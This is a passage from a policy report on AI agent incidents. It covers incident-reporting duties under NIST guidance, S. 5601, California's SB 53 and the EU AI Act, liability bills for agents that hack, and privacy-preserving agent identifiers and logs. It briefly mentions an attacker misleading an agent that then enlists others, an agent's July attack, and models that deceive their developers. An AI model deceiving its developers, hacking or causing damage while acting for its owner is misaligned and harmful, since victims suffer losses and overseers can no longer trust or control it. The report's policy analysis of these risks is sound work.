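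This distinction could be hard to apply in a network. If an attacker misleads one agent and that agent asks ten others for help, investigators would have to decide whether the ten were following the attacker's instruction or the first agent's. They could avoid this problem by reporting the whole episode first and classifying it later.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a proposed update to NIST's main guidance on incident response. One part would cover attacks against AI systems, and another might cover harm from misuse or malfunction.

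### Bills and binding duties

S. 5601, a US Senate bill introduced on 29 September, would require some Pentagon suppliers to report, within 72 hours, anything that posed an acute national security risk. It would cover companies that have AI contracts worth at least $100 million and either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* reported in October that the bill was before the Senate Armed Services Committee. The bill mainly addresses espionage, theft and sabotage, so the 72-hour rule might not cover an agent's attack on an unrelated company.

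California already has a binding law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Since January 2026, it has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. For example, a loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone, but the July attack injured nobody. A developer must also report a model that deceived it in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, though people could disagree about whether a particular deception did so.

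The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act suggests reporting serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. But lawyers could dispute how far these duties apply to a research model that a company never releases. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, whether or not AI is involved.

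| Measure | Legal force | Time allowed for a report | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Voluntary | 6 or 12 business days, with no limit for complex cases | In use since September |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | No fixed limit | Published in October |
| S. 5601 | None yet | 72 hours for acute national security risks | In committee when last reported |
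| California's SB 53 | Law | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | In force |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law | Without undue delay | In force |

Other rules are coming. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to pass a requirement for annual independent audits of leading models. A draft U.S. House bill would require the largest developers to report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's rules. It would also block state laws on AI model development for three years.

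The present Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control the new Congress with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). President Trump has repeatedly opposed new AI rules. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if everyone votes, so a new law would need either his agreement or the votes of many Republicans.

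### Who pays

Reporting an incident doesn't compensate the people it harmed. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would apply America's main anti-hacking law to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would also be liable if they had reason to know of an agent's hacking abilities and failed to take reasonable precautions. The bill would make people and companies liable rather than the agents themselves, since an agent has no money to pay damages.

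The bill would help a victim like Hugging Face more than the drug maker, whose insulin spoiled without any hacking. The drug maker would rely on its contract. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they compensate private individuals, not companies that lose cargo.

Heavy liability can discourage companies from admitting what went wrong. Aviation deals with this by separating accident investigations from court cases. The proposed ROOT CAUSE Act would do something similar for major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. Its investigations board would look for causes but have no power to punish, and nobody would face liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Victims could still sue, but they would need other evidence to prove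 their case.

### Answerable agents and private users

The main objection to identifiers and logs is that they record what people do as well as what agents do. The freight company's log shows why its agent booked forty lorries, but a personal agent's log may contain its owner's medical questions and messages from the owner's friends. If the agent shows the same identifier to every website, the websites can also combine their records of its visits.

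Supporters of agent identifiers can point to number plates, which let the victim of a hit-and-run find the driver without requiring all drivers to display their names. But police cameras now read plates automatically and can reconstruct people's journeys. Agent identifiers introduced to deal with accidents could likewise be used to track everyone.

Group signatures, a cryptographic method that David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst described in 1991, offer a partial answer. They let a member of a group sign a message without revealing which member signed it, but a designated authority can identify the signer if necessary. With such signatures, the freight company could check that an unknown agent had a registered owner, and a court could order the authority to name that owner if the agent caused a loss.

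This gives the authority a lot of power, but designers can divide it. Suppose five trustees each hold part of the key and any three together can reveal a name. If each has a 5% chance of being corrupt or hacked, independently of the others, there is about a 0.12% chance that at least three are, compared with 5% for a single authority. The calculation fails if one government can compel all five, so the trustees should be in different countries.

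Personhood credentials, which Steven Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024, reveal even less. They let someone prove to a website that they are a real person without saying who they are. This could stop one person from posing as a thousand people who each own an agent, but a victim still wouldn't know whom to sue.

Conditional disclosure works for logs too. The owner could keep the log encrypted and release only the entries about a disputed booking. Deleting old entries protects privacy, but a company that deletes everything after 30 days can't investigate a problem that appears after six months. It would make sense to keep payment records longer than records of pages read. Similarly, an agent that only reads public pages has much less need for an identifier than an agent that spends money or changes other people's files.

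None of this stops criminals from running agents without identifiers. Websites could refuse such agents, but if they accepted identifiers from only a few large companies, small developers and people who run their own agents would lose access too.

### The case for international rules

Within one second, an agent can use a model from one country, a server in another and a website in a third. If these countries don't recognise one another's identifiers or court orders, a harmful agent's owner can choose the least cooperative country. An incident report is also less useful if the victims are abroad and only the developer's government receives it.

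Finance and public health offer precedents for international cooperation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments backed a worldwide 20-character code that identifies companies and other legal entities in financial transactions. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency. Cooperation on AI agents is more modest so far. In May 2026, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued joint guidance on adopting agents, according to CISA (2026), but the guidance is not binding.

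A treaty could do harm if it gave repressive governments the names of agents' owners. Governments may also hide embarrassing incidents, as China did early in the SARS outbreak of 2003. A narrow agreement would avoid some of these problems. Countries could adopt a common format for incident reports, keep an emergency contact available day and night, and accept one another's identifiers without sharing the owners' names. A request for a name could still go through a court in the owner's country, which might refuse if the agent had only criticised a foreign government.
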